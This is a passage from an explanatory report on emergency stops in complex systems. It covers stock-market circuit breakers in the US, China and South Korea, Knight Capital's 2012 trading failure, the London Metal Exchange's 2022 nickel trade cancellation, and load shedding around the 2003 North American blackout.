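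A difference-in-differences study of March 2020 found less favorable results. This method compares the change around a halt with the change in a comparison group that did not go through it. Just after reopening, volatility was higher and spreads, the gaps between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, were wider. Both sets of results can be true because the minutes before a 7% halt are among the worst of the year, so a market that has just restarted can be in better shape than it was then but still worse than in normal trading. The halts most likely did some good and a modest amount of harm, with the harm concentrated in the first minutes after the restart.

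The World Federation of Exchanges also looked for the *magnet effect*, the tendency of traders to rush to trade as a halt threshold nears, which makes the halt more likely. It found that traders instead held back from aggressive orders just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group's data for 18 March are consistent with this finding. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January levels for most groups of shares.

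However, March 2020 was a poor test of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. One halt came a second after the opening, too soon for anyone to act ahead of it, and the halts on 9 and 12 March came after only about five minutes of trading. Traders had a morning to watch the market approach the threshold only on 18 March. The fear of a magnet effect comes mainly from China.

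### China's circuit breaker lasted four days

Chinese shares crashed in the summer of 2015, and the authorities responded with a circuit breaker that began on the first trading day of 2016. It used the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A fall of 5% stopped all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day. (It applied to rises as well.)

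On Monday 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1:10 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within about seven minutes the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the index was down 5% about 12 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the index took only a minute or two to reach 7%, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and has not brought it back.

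The regulator's spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls, but that it had not worked as intended and had a certain magnet effect. Some investors had sold early because the threshold was close, which made the index reach it faster.

After the first halt in China, the index was two percentage points from a second threshold that would stop trading until the next day. Anyone who might need cash that afternoon therefore had a reason to sell immediately, and potential buyers had a reason to wait. In the US rule, the second threshold is six points below the first, and reaching it halts trading for only another 15 minutes. Even on 16 March 2020, the worst of the four days, the S&P 500 closed down 12% without a second halt.

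The Chinese rule also covered shares that already had their own limits. Most Chinese shares could not move more than 10% in a day, so the market-wide threshold added a second limit that could be reached first.

### How a threshold can pull the price towards it

The simplest account of the magnet effect is a rush for the exit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, set it out in a 1994 model in which traders who fear that a halt will lock them in bring their trades forward. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing found a less obvious route in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model the effect appears even though nobody panics and everyone understands the rule. It works like this:

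1. Investors disagree about what shares are worth. Optimists borrow money from pessimists in order to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford.
2. While the market is open, the price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Borrowing is manageable because optimists can sell a little at a time as the price falls.
3. A halt takes this option away. An investor with debts who cannot sell might be ruined before trading resumes, so in the model nobody is willing to enter a halt with borrowed money.
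4. At the threshold, optimists therefore have to sell down their borrowed positions, and only pessimists are left to buy. The price has to be one that pessimists will accept.
5. Everyone can see this coming, so the price starts to slide towards the pessimists' valuation before it gets to the threshold. Each piece of bad news now moves the price further than it would in a market without a breaker. Volatility rises, and so does the chance of a halt.

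A made-up example illustrates the size of the pull. A share closes at $100, and trading halts if the price falls to $93. Optimists, who own 90% of the wealth, think the share is worth $100.30, and pessimists think it is worth $97.30, so the weighted average is $100. Without a breaker, the price would reach $93 only after bad news worth $7. With a breaker, the price at the moment of the halt must equal the pessimists' valuation, which reaches $93 after bad news worth only $4.30. The $4.30 of bad news therefore causes a $7 fall, and the market stops on a day when it would otherwise have lost less than 5%.

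The effect is strongest when pessimists hold only a small part of the wealth, because the normal price is then close to what optimists think the market is worth and has further to fall when pessimists start to set it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on which of two reasons for trading is more important. Some people trade to share risk, so that those who can best bear a loss hold more of it. A halt prevents this just when it is most useful, which leaves investors worse off. Others trade because of mistaken beliefs, and a halt limits how much they can lose by acting on them.

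The model depends most on its third step, which is too strong for short halts. Investors keep their loans through a 15-minute pause because shares are unlikely to lose most of their value in that time. Being unable to trade until the next day, or for an unknown time, is much more frightening. The model therefore fits China's 7% threshold better than the American one, and it is a good argument for keeping halts short and announcing in advance when they will end.

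### What the Chinese data can settle

Most studies of the Chinese trading records find a magnet effect, but at least one does not. The disagreement is not surprising, since there were only two halts to study, both within four days.

A market approaching a 7% loss is already falling fast, so fast selling near the threshold could be the magnet effect or ordinary panic that would have looked the same without the rule. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how the market would have behaved that day without the threshold. Chinese shares could crash without one, as they did on 24 August 2015, when the main Shanghai index fell 8.5% four months before the rule took effect.

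China's currency was also falling, and a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January 2016, so investors expected a wave of selling. The regulator announced new limits on those sales on the day of the second closure. The market's behaviour in the following days therefore can't show what removing the breaker did on its own.

Still, the market lost two percentage points within a minute or two of reopening from a pause meant to calm people, which is what the theory predicts when the next threshold is close and triggers a severe halt. It is reasonable to think that the rule made both days worse, but much harder to say by how much. Whichever study is right, the design was poor, because a first halt should not leave the market close to triggering a much longer one.

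### South Korea's 11 halts in 2026

South Korea now provides far more cases than China did. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the country's three-stage rule. When the KOSPI, the main share index, has been at least 8% below its previous close for one minute, the Korea Exchange stops all trading on that market for 20 minutes. A ten-minute auction follows, so normal trading resumes after half an hour. A 15% fall brings a second halt of the same kind, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The one-minute condition, which the US rule lacks, is a sensible protection against false alarms. The smaller KOSDAQ market has its own circuit breaker with the same percentages.

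The rule began in 1998, and the KOSPI had only six halts before 2026. The halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year and the eleventh ever, according to Herald Business (2026). By 6 November the year's total had reached 11, according to *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026). Some English-language reports give ten, a mistake that seems to have begun in July. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called the 13 July halt the seventh of the year, and The Korea Times then called the 29 July halt the eighth, omitting the one on 28 July.

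These are the 11 dates, with the causes that news reports gave at the time:

| Date in 2026 | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Crisis between the United States and Iran |
| 9 March | Surge in oil prices |
| 8 June | Fall in chip shares, fear of higher US interest rates |
| 23 June | Sell-off in US technology shares |
| 26 June | Worries about demand for memory chips, profit-taking |
| 7 July | Doubts that AI-related earnings would last |
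| 13 July | New strikes between the United States and Iran |
| 28 July | Middle East tensions, oil prices, US interest rates |
| 29 July | Doubts about spending on AI |
| 15 October | High US inflation, doubts about spending on AI |
| 6 November | Fear of new US rules on AI data centres |

Every fall on the list had some real news behind it, though journalists' explanations of a day's share prices deserve limited trust. Most of the falls involved Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two memory-chip makers that dominate the index. On 15 October Samsung Electronics was down 9.7% and SK hynix 11.35%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026). A market-wide halt is a blunt response to trouble in two companies. On 26 June a halt stopped trading in everything on the KOSPI, including Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which was down less than 1% about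 an hour later.

Prices followed no consistent pattern after the halts. On 23 June the KOSPI was down a little over 8% when trading stopped and about 10% at the close. It climbed back to 9,000 points in two days, then fell again on 26 June (김, 2026, *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*). That day it was down 8.19% at the halt but only 5% to 6% at the close. On 28 July trading halted with the index at about 6,210 points, and it halted again the next day. By 30 July the index was at 5,593.56, about 10% below its level at the 28 July halt.

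The most recent halt began at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November, three minutes after the opening. US shares had fallen sharply overnight, and the KOSPI opened only 2.24% down before dropping past 8%. The magnet effect could explain such a fast fall, but it could equally be overnight news reaching prices as one share after another began to trade. The index was down 8.55% during the halt, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The pause did not bring immediate calm, and the exchange had to restrict program trading at 9:34, about a minute after the auction was due to end. The KOSPI later recovered some of its loss and closed down 6.02%. Foreign investors sold a net 2.77 trillion won of shares and Korean institutions bought 1.7 trillion, according to 윤 (2026), in *'검은 금요일' 5000선 간신히 지킨 코스피⋯외국인 2.8조 '팔자'*, which also gives the closing figure.

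In 2010, buyers disappeared from the E-mini market for a few minutes, and a pause gave them time to return. In Seoul in 2026, investors kept changing their minds about what AI companies and their suppliers were worth. A 20-minute pause can help investors trade at sensible prices while they reassess, but it can't settle what the companies are worth, so it is unsurprising that the index often fell again later.

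### An alarm every other day

After the November halt, the exchange restricted program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares together. This restriction, called a *sidecar*, is milder than a halt. If futures on the 200 largest KOSPI companies rise or fall by 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes to keep a shock in futures from spreading automatically to shares.

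By early September 2026, the KOSPI and KOSDAQ had set off a record 77 sidecars that year, about one every two trading days. The column *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* (이, 2026) warns that investors will start to treat such a frequent alarm as everyday noise. In July, *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026) quoted critics who wanted the exchange to redesign or abolish sidecars, and reported that the exchange refused to abolish them for now.

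Sidecars do not always prevent larger halts. On 26 June one came at 11:12 a.m., and the full circuit breaker followed 58 minutes later. Sidecars may still slow some falls that never reach 8%, though this is harder to observe. But the columnist's worry is reasonable, because people respond less to the 77th alarm than to the first. A calculation that treats each alarm separately would miss this effect and favour a sensitive trigger, since each five-minute restriction does little harm.

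### Funds that have to sell when prices fall

Politicians and regulators mostly blamed the swings on single-stock leveraged funds, which went on sale in South Korea on 27 May 2026. These funds multiply the daily gain or loss on one company's shares, usually Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. *Tighter ETF rules likely as gov't moves to strengthen investor protection* (Jun, 2026) reported in July that the funds had drawn criticism for making the market more volatile.

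The arithmetic supports the complaint. Take a fund that has 100 billion won of investors' money and promises twice the daily return on a share. It needs exposure to 200 billion won of shares. If the share falls 10%, the exposure shrinks to 180 billion, and the investors' money shrinks by 20 billion to 80 billion. Twice 80 billion is 160 billion, so the fund must sell 20 billion won of exposure to restore its ratio. For a fund with leverage *L*, assets *A* and a daily return *r* on the share, the required trade is

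L × (L − 1) × r × A

which is negative, a sale, whenever *r* is negative. The fund has to sell because the price fell, whatever anyone thinks the share is worth. When the price rises it has to buy, so it pushes in the same direction as the market both ways.

Forced sales on borrowed money work similarly. An investor who borrows from a broker to buy shares must keep the shares' value above the loan by a required margin. If the value falls below that level and the investor cannot add cash, the broker sells the shares. A 20-minute halt may give a few investors time to find the money, but it doesn't reduce the debt, and a fund that still has to sell will do so when trading resumes.

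The timing only partly supports the accusation. Nine of the year's 11 halts came after the leveraged funds arrived, but the two in March came before. The funds also appeared near the top of a boom in chip shares, and a reversal in those shares would have moved the index sharply even without the funds. The funds probably made the falls worse, but they probably did not cause most of them.

The authorities restricted the funds in steps. On 16 July they temporarily banned new ones, according to CNA's *South Korea Market Volatility* (2026). When asked that day about suspending trading in the existing funds, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the regulator, said this could have even worse side effects, according to RYT9's *เกาหลีใต้จ่อประกาศมาตรการใหม่คุมเข้มกองทุน ETF เลเวอเรจหุ้นรายตัว*. A suspension would have left existing owners unable to sell a leveraged investment in a falling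 market.

After the halts of 28 and 29 July, the government held an emergency meeting and said it would cap these funds as a share of each investor's portfolio and make them more expensive to trade, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). A higher minimum cash deposit was due to take effect on 31 July. The regulator also planned to revise the law to give itself clearer powers to stabilise the market, according to Prokerala's *Measures to cool leveraged ETF market to come 'as early as possible'* (2026).

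The circuit breaker did not change, and the November halt used the same 8% threshold and 20-minute pause. Later that month the government turned to supporting prices directly. *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans* (Lee, 2026) reports that the KOSPI closed at 4,708.54 on 23 November, its lowest since January, while officials prepared to activate a stabilisation fund and make it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. The index lost more than 6% on 25 November and 5% on 4 December. Both falls were smaller than 8% at the close, so getting fairly close to the threshold does not always cause the market to reach it.

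## Knight Capital and the London Metal Exchange

A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, but when the fault lies inside one firm, that firm has to stop its own trading. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, took about 45 minutes to stop software that was buying and selling shares by mistake, and lost more than $460 million. On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) stopped its nickel market, decided within four hours that this was not enough, and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight.

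### One server out of eight

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the most detailed public account of Knight's failure. The firm accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent these to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, so it would keep ordering shares without end if anyone switched it on.

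In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code marked the programme's orders by reusing a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was harmless on any server where the new code had replaced the old, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

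From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a SMARS error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, placed for trading before the market opened, had triggered the error because of the same missing code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault. The wording can't have helped, since staff would expect a function retired nine years earlier to be disabled.

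### Why undoing the change made things worse

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is often a good repair, but here it spread the fault from one server to all eight. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too.

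The old software had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. To restore the previous day's conditions, Knight would have had to stop accepting flagged orders as well as remove the new code. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have been simpler and would not have required anyone to understand the fault.

### Why Knight could not stop

Knight had no automatic limit that could stop the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew on average by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

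Diagnosis was slow for a related reason. Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening, but it held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sounded no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so staff tried to fix it instead. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, while the router carried only about 1% of US share trading. Switching it off for 15 minutes would have annoyed customers, but it would almost certainly have cost Knight far less than one more minute of Power Peg. By the break-even rule, even a small chance that the trades were a mistake justified a halt.

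An earlier accident could have exposed the problem. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### What the rules require of a kill switch

The SEC adopted the main US rule, its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in 2010, before Knight failed. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if they look erroneous or duplicated. It does not require a kill switch. Brokers must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the accident, but it mistakenly certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

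Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. One lesson the law firm WilmerHale draws from the case in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

The European Union's rule is more explicit. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. They must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

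Knight would have needed more than the power to cancel waiting orders, because many of its orders had already been executed and its router kept sending new ones. A useful kill switch also has to block new orders, though it still leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken. The American approach of preset limits is better suited to a fault as fast as Knight's, because a limit can take effect in a second, while a person may take several minutes to decide whether to use a kill switch. But a limit only catches what its designers thought to measure, so a firm needs both preset limits and a kill switch.

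### A squeeze in nickel

Knight bore the loss on its unwanted trades. Ten years later, the London Metal Exchange decided that the losing side of a morning's trading should not have to bear its losses.

The LME is the world's main market for industrial metals. A trader with a *short position* there has promised to deliver metal later at a price fixed now, and loses money if the price rises. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, stands between every buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called *margin*, from the exchange's members, and demands more in a *margin call* when prices move against them.

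Suppose a producer has promised to sell 10,000 tonnes of nickel at $29,000 a tonne, and the price rises to $48,000. The producer now has a $190 million loss on the contract and has to find that much cash quickly, even if it has plenty of nickel in the ground. If it can't, it has to buy back the contract. Its buying pushes the price up further, which causes larger margin calls for everyone else with a short position, a process known as a short squeeze.

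That is roughly what happened after Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Home (2023) reported that four large holders of short positions and one financial firm on the other side were at the centre of it. Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel, held a large short position. Much of the risk lay in private deals outside the exchange, which the LME could not see.

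The times and most of the prices below come from the *Final Notice* (2025) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, explained why it fined the exchange.

| London time | Nickel price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opened |
| 7 March, 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closed |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff switched off the price bands |
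| 8 March, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaked |
| 8 March, 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Executives met and decided to suspend trading |
| 8 March, 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | The suspension began |
| 8 March, 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The exchange announced the cancellations |

### The night shift switched off the brake

Unlike Knight, the LME had an automatic control. Its price bands rejected orders too far from recent prices. One band limited the gap between consecutive trades, and a wider one limited how far the price could move in an hour. The wider band had never constrained trading in any metal until the early hours of 7 March. Staff responded by widening it from $2,350 to $6,000.

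A small team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the market overnight. On 8 March the price bands kept rejecting orders, and traders phoned and emailed to complain. At 4:49 a.m. the team switched the bands off. No written policy covered this decision, and colleagues in London had done the same several times the day before. The team had learned to watch for typing errors and faulty algorithms, and it saw its job as letting intentional trades through.

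In the next 79 minutes, the price rose by more than $41,000. At one point, two consecutive trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300. Under the $6,000 band, a steady rise at the hourly limit would have added only about $8,000 in that time. The band would have given the exchange time to react if someone with the authority to do so had been awake, but it would not have ended the squeeze. At $6,000 an hour, nickel could still have reached about $80,000 by 8:15.

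The night staff could remove the market's only automatic protection without asking anyone, but only senior managers, who were all off duty in London, could suspend trading. The exchange had a written "Kill Switch Procedure" that let the trading operations team stop its electronic platform with approval, but nobody had trained the team to treat an extreme price as a reason to ask for approval.

The managers had also had a warning. On the afternoon of 7 March, a committee considered a price limit and decided against it, partly because it feared unintended consequences. One board member also thought that a halt would only delay volatility until the reopening, a reasonable worry given what happened with the overnight limits on US futures in 2020. Nobody told the Hong Kong team about the committee's discussion or asked the team to phone if the price kept rising. The team's routine warnings went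 to mailboxes that nobody read at night. When Hong Kong staff had asked about a circuit breaker the previous morning, a colleague in London replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe".

Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, happened to wake at about 5:30 and check the price. By about 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly, but the exchange took almost two and a half more hours to stop trading.

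### Why the exchange undid the trades

A suspension prevents new trades, but the old ones and the margin due on them remain, so stopping the market did not make it safe. At the 7 a.m. price, margin calls would have come to $19.75 billion, nearly three times the previous day's record. According to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), the exchange expected at least five members to default and thought at least four more might.

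At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives discussed four options:

1. *Keep the trades and collect margin at that morning's prices.* Members would probably default. LME Clear would then take over their short positions and have to buy nickel to close them, which would raise the price and bankrupt more members. Its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called this a "death spiral".
2. *Keep the trades but collect margin at Monday's closing price of $48,078.* This would require only $570 million more. But LME Clear would be guaranteeing trades at up to $100,000 a tonne with collateral based on less than half that price.
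3. *Keep the trades but change their prices.* This would force people into deals they had never agreed to.
4. *Cancel the trades.*

The London Metal Exchange chose to cancel the nickel trades. Nobody could say when during the night the market had become disorderly, so the exchange went back to the last state it trusted, Monday's close. Knight's staff had tried something similar by going back to their old software, but they did it while the system was still running.

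The second option is the most plausible alternative, and Elliott Associates, an investment firm, later argued for it in court. The judges noted that the spiral could not have started that morning because the market was closed. But the exchange would have had to reopen eventually, with the $100,000 trades still on its books, and members already short of cash might have defaulted even on the smaller margin call. Cancelling the trades was probably the least bad choice left by 9 a.m.

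Cancelling trades would have been much less clearly necessary if the exchange had stopped the market four hours earlier, when the price was $60,000. If margin calls rose in proportion to the price, members would have owed roughly $7.4 billion, similar to the total for 7 March, which they had struggled to pay but mostly did. A second bill of that size might still have caused some of them to default, but the exchange would have had far fewer trades to cancel and a better chance of letting them stand.

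### Who gained and who lost

The cancelled trades were worth $13.4 billion, by the FCA's count. Firms that had bought nickel at up to $100,000 a tonne no longer had to pay for it. Firms with short positions escaped the margin calls, and LME Clear escaped the defaults. (Not every buyer benefited straight away. A firm that had bought that morning to close a short position found that the position was open again, in a market where it could no longer trade.)

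The sellers lost their profits. Elliott had expected since 2021 that nickel would rise, and had bought options to buy it at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne. It sold when the price soared. Elliott put its lost profit at about $456 million, and Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023).

As with the cancelled share trades of 2010, the cancellation may also discourage the people who could calm the next crisis. In a short squeeze, those people are the sellers. Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, quoted Jane Street's view that traders "should have confidence that trades entered in good faith are respected".

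### Eight days to reopen

The nickel market stayed closed until 8 a.m. on 16 March. By then Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company, so it was less likely to have to buy nickel at any price. The exchange had also introduced limits intended to keep nickel's price from moving more than 15% in a day.

On the morning trading reopened, a system error let a small number of electronic trades through below the new lower price limit, which was the main safeguard for the restart. The exchange stopped electronic trading again and cancelled those trades too. Overnight trading, during Asian business hours, didn't return until March 2023.

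The E-mini pause lasted five seconds, but the nickel suspension had to last until a company had arranged its finances, and no trading rule could make that happen quickly.

### The review, the courts and the fine

The London Metal Exchange (LME) commissioned the consultancy Oliver Wyman to investigate. Its report, published with the exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023), blamed large short positions spread across many brokers and private deals, a shortage of willing sellers, and ineffective price controls. The regulators' limits on positions were too high to have much effect. Oliver Wyman recommended better volatility controls, closer monitoring of private deals, and rehearsed plans for extreme events. It did not examine the exchange's decisions, which the exchange had left to the regulators' reviews.

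Both sides found support in the report. Chamberlain blamed the lack of information about positions held off the exchange, while a critic quoted by the South China Morning Post said the report confirmed that the LME "lacked the systems and controls" to manage the crisis. Both claims can be true. The FCA agreed that the private deals were the largest cause of the price swings, but the exchange did not need to see those deals to notice that the price of nickel had doubled overnight.

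In court, the exchange won twice. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Jane Street did not appeal, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. Elliott made several arguments, and the main ones failed for these reasons:

- *The exchange had no power to cancel.* The law required the exchange to have this power for exceptional cases, and the judges thought this case was clearly exceptional.
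- *It should have heard from the sellers first.* A meeting with everyone affected could have pushed the decision to the next day, with LME Clear short of collateral and other metals still trading.
- *It should have investigated the cause.* Chamberlain did not know about the short squeeze in any detail, or that his own staff had switched off the price bands. The judges held that neither fact would have made the market any less disorderly.
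- *The cancellation took Elliott's property.* Linklaters, a law firm, explains that the appeal judges did treat the trades as property, unlike the High Court, but property that was always subject to the exchange's power to cancel.

The last of these is hard on traders, because it means a deal on the exchange can be less final than it looks. After the first ruling, Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement", according to Mining Weekly's *LME triumphs in lawsuit over cancelled nickel trades*. The judges' third point is the most useful for emergency stops in general. Someone who has to halt a system in a crisis needs enough evidence that something is badly wrong, and can leave the explanation for later, whereas Knight's staff looked for the explanation first.

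The courts considered only whether the cancellation was lawful. In March 2025 the FCA found that the exchange had not been well run and fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. The fine, about $11.9 million according to *UK watchdog fines London Metal Exchange over handling of 2022 nickel crisis*, was almost the same as Knight's penalty and was the first such action against a UK exchange. The FCA criticised the exchange for failing to train its staff, for leaving the overnight market to people who didn't know when to call for help, and for having no policy on switching off the price bands.

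The FCA did not accuse the exchange of acting deliberately or recklessly, and credited it for the independent review and the reforms that followed. Members now report their large private positions every week. But the exchange had kept no reliable record of its price band settings, and it did not tell the FCA until 19 May 2022 that staff had switched the bands off, although senior managers had known since about 9 March, the day after they cancelled the trades.

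## Cutting off some customers to save the grid: 2003 and 2021

An exchange can stop all trading and reopen the following week, but a power grid that stops completely is much harder to restart. When electricity runs short, grid operators therefore try to halt only part of the grid, cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Engineers call this *load shedding* ("load" means demand). On 14 August 2003, nobody shed load around Cleveland, Ohio, in time, and a blackout spread to an area with about 50 million people. In February 2021, the operators of the Texas grid shed load with minutes to spare, but the power cuts lasted for days in freezing weather and many people died.

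### Why supply must match demand every second

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce nearly all of it at the moment somebody uses it. When a family in Cleveland switches on an air conditioner, a generator somewhere has to produce slightly more power straight away.

Operators can tell whether supply and demand match from the grid's *frequency*. The current in a grid repeatedly reverses direction, and in North America it should complete 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Large generators spin in step with it. If customers draw more power than the power stations are producing, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If there is too much supply, the frequency rises.

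Automatic controls correct small changes by turning generators up or down. Once no generator has capacity to spare, operators have to reduce demand instead.

Grid operators can't let the frequency fall, because a turbine running at the wrong speed vibrates and can break its blades. Protective devices therefore disconnect generators when the frequency gets too low. This protects the machines but leaves the grid even shorter of power, so load shedding has to happen before the generators disconnect.

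When the frequency falls slowly, control room staff tell local electricity companies how many megawatts to cut, and the companies choose which districts lose power. Ideally they rotate the cuts so that nobody is without power for long. When the frequency falls too fast for phone calls, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers. They usually disconnect the first block at 59.3 Hz and the last just above 57.5 Hz, where generators start to disconnect. Some companies also have relays that disconnect customers when the local voltage is low, which can happen while the frequency is normal.

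### The alarm that failed silently

The fullest account of the 2003 blackout is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It traces the trouble to FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid in northern Ohio. On a hot but not exceptional afternoon, FirstEnergy lost four of its main lines in an hour:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency limit | Why it disconnected |
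|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 4:06 p.m. | Sammis–Star | About 120% | A relay reacted to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

The first three lines disconnected while carrying loads within their limits, because FirstEnergy had let the trees under them grow too tall. Each time a line disconnected, its power moved to the remaining lines and loaded them more heavily.

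FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice because their alarm software had stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm, and nothing warned them that it had. The main server running the software failed at 2:41. A backup server automatically took over the software in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic messages about both failures and restarted the main server at 3:08. They thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working or tell the operators that anything had been wrong.

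The rest of the control system was still collecting accurate data, which the operators could have checked screen by screen, but they had no reason to think they needed to. They took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. When a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, called to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. A tree-trimming crew saw the second line touch a tree, but reported it 13 minutes later and named the wrong line. An operator finally told the computer staff at 3:42, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

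A full restart of the monitoring system would have repaired the alarms, as it did early the next morning. The staff considered one but judged it too risky, because the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

MISO, which oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest, could have caught the problem, but its own software for spotting dangerous overloads was out of action for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off the program's automatic schedule to fix an error, forgotten to turn it back on and gone to lunch.

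### The 1,500 megawatts nobody cut

After the third line failed, power moved onto smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to disconnect. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used simulations to estimate how much load shedding could have stopped this. Cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its limit to 101%, and probably kept it in service. Before 3:41, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts might have been enough, so the 25-minute delay made the necessary cut considerably larger.

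The investigators wrote in one place that the larger cut could have averted the blackout and in another that it might have. Even if it only might have, the argument for shedding load is strong. A cut of 1,500 megawatts would have been about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, while the blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. If every lost megawatt does the same harm and both interruptions last equally long, the cut was worth making if the chance of a blackout was above roughly 2.4%. The break-even point was probably lower, since parts of the United States waited four days for power and a planned cut could have been much shorter.

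FirstEnergy's operators did not shed load mainly because they did not know they had an emergency. The company never declared one. But several other things would have made a cut difficult even if they had known:

- *The automatic relays measured the wrong thing.* Northern Ohio had some load shedding that responded to low frequency, but the frequency was normal. The problem was overloaded lines and low voltage in one area, and FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding for that.
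- *The manual plan was for a different emergency.* It assumed a general shortage of electricity and relied largely on sending staff out to switch districts off and on in turn. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of them remotely.
- *Others tried a slower remedy.* American Electric Power asked for a 350-megawatt reduction in the electricity that companies were trading across the region. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and this one would hardly have helped.
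- *Nobody had practised.* FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had never experienced a major disturbance, even in a simulator.

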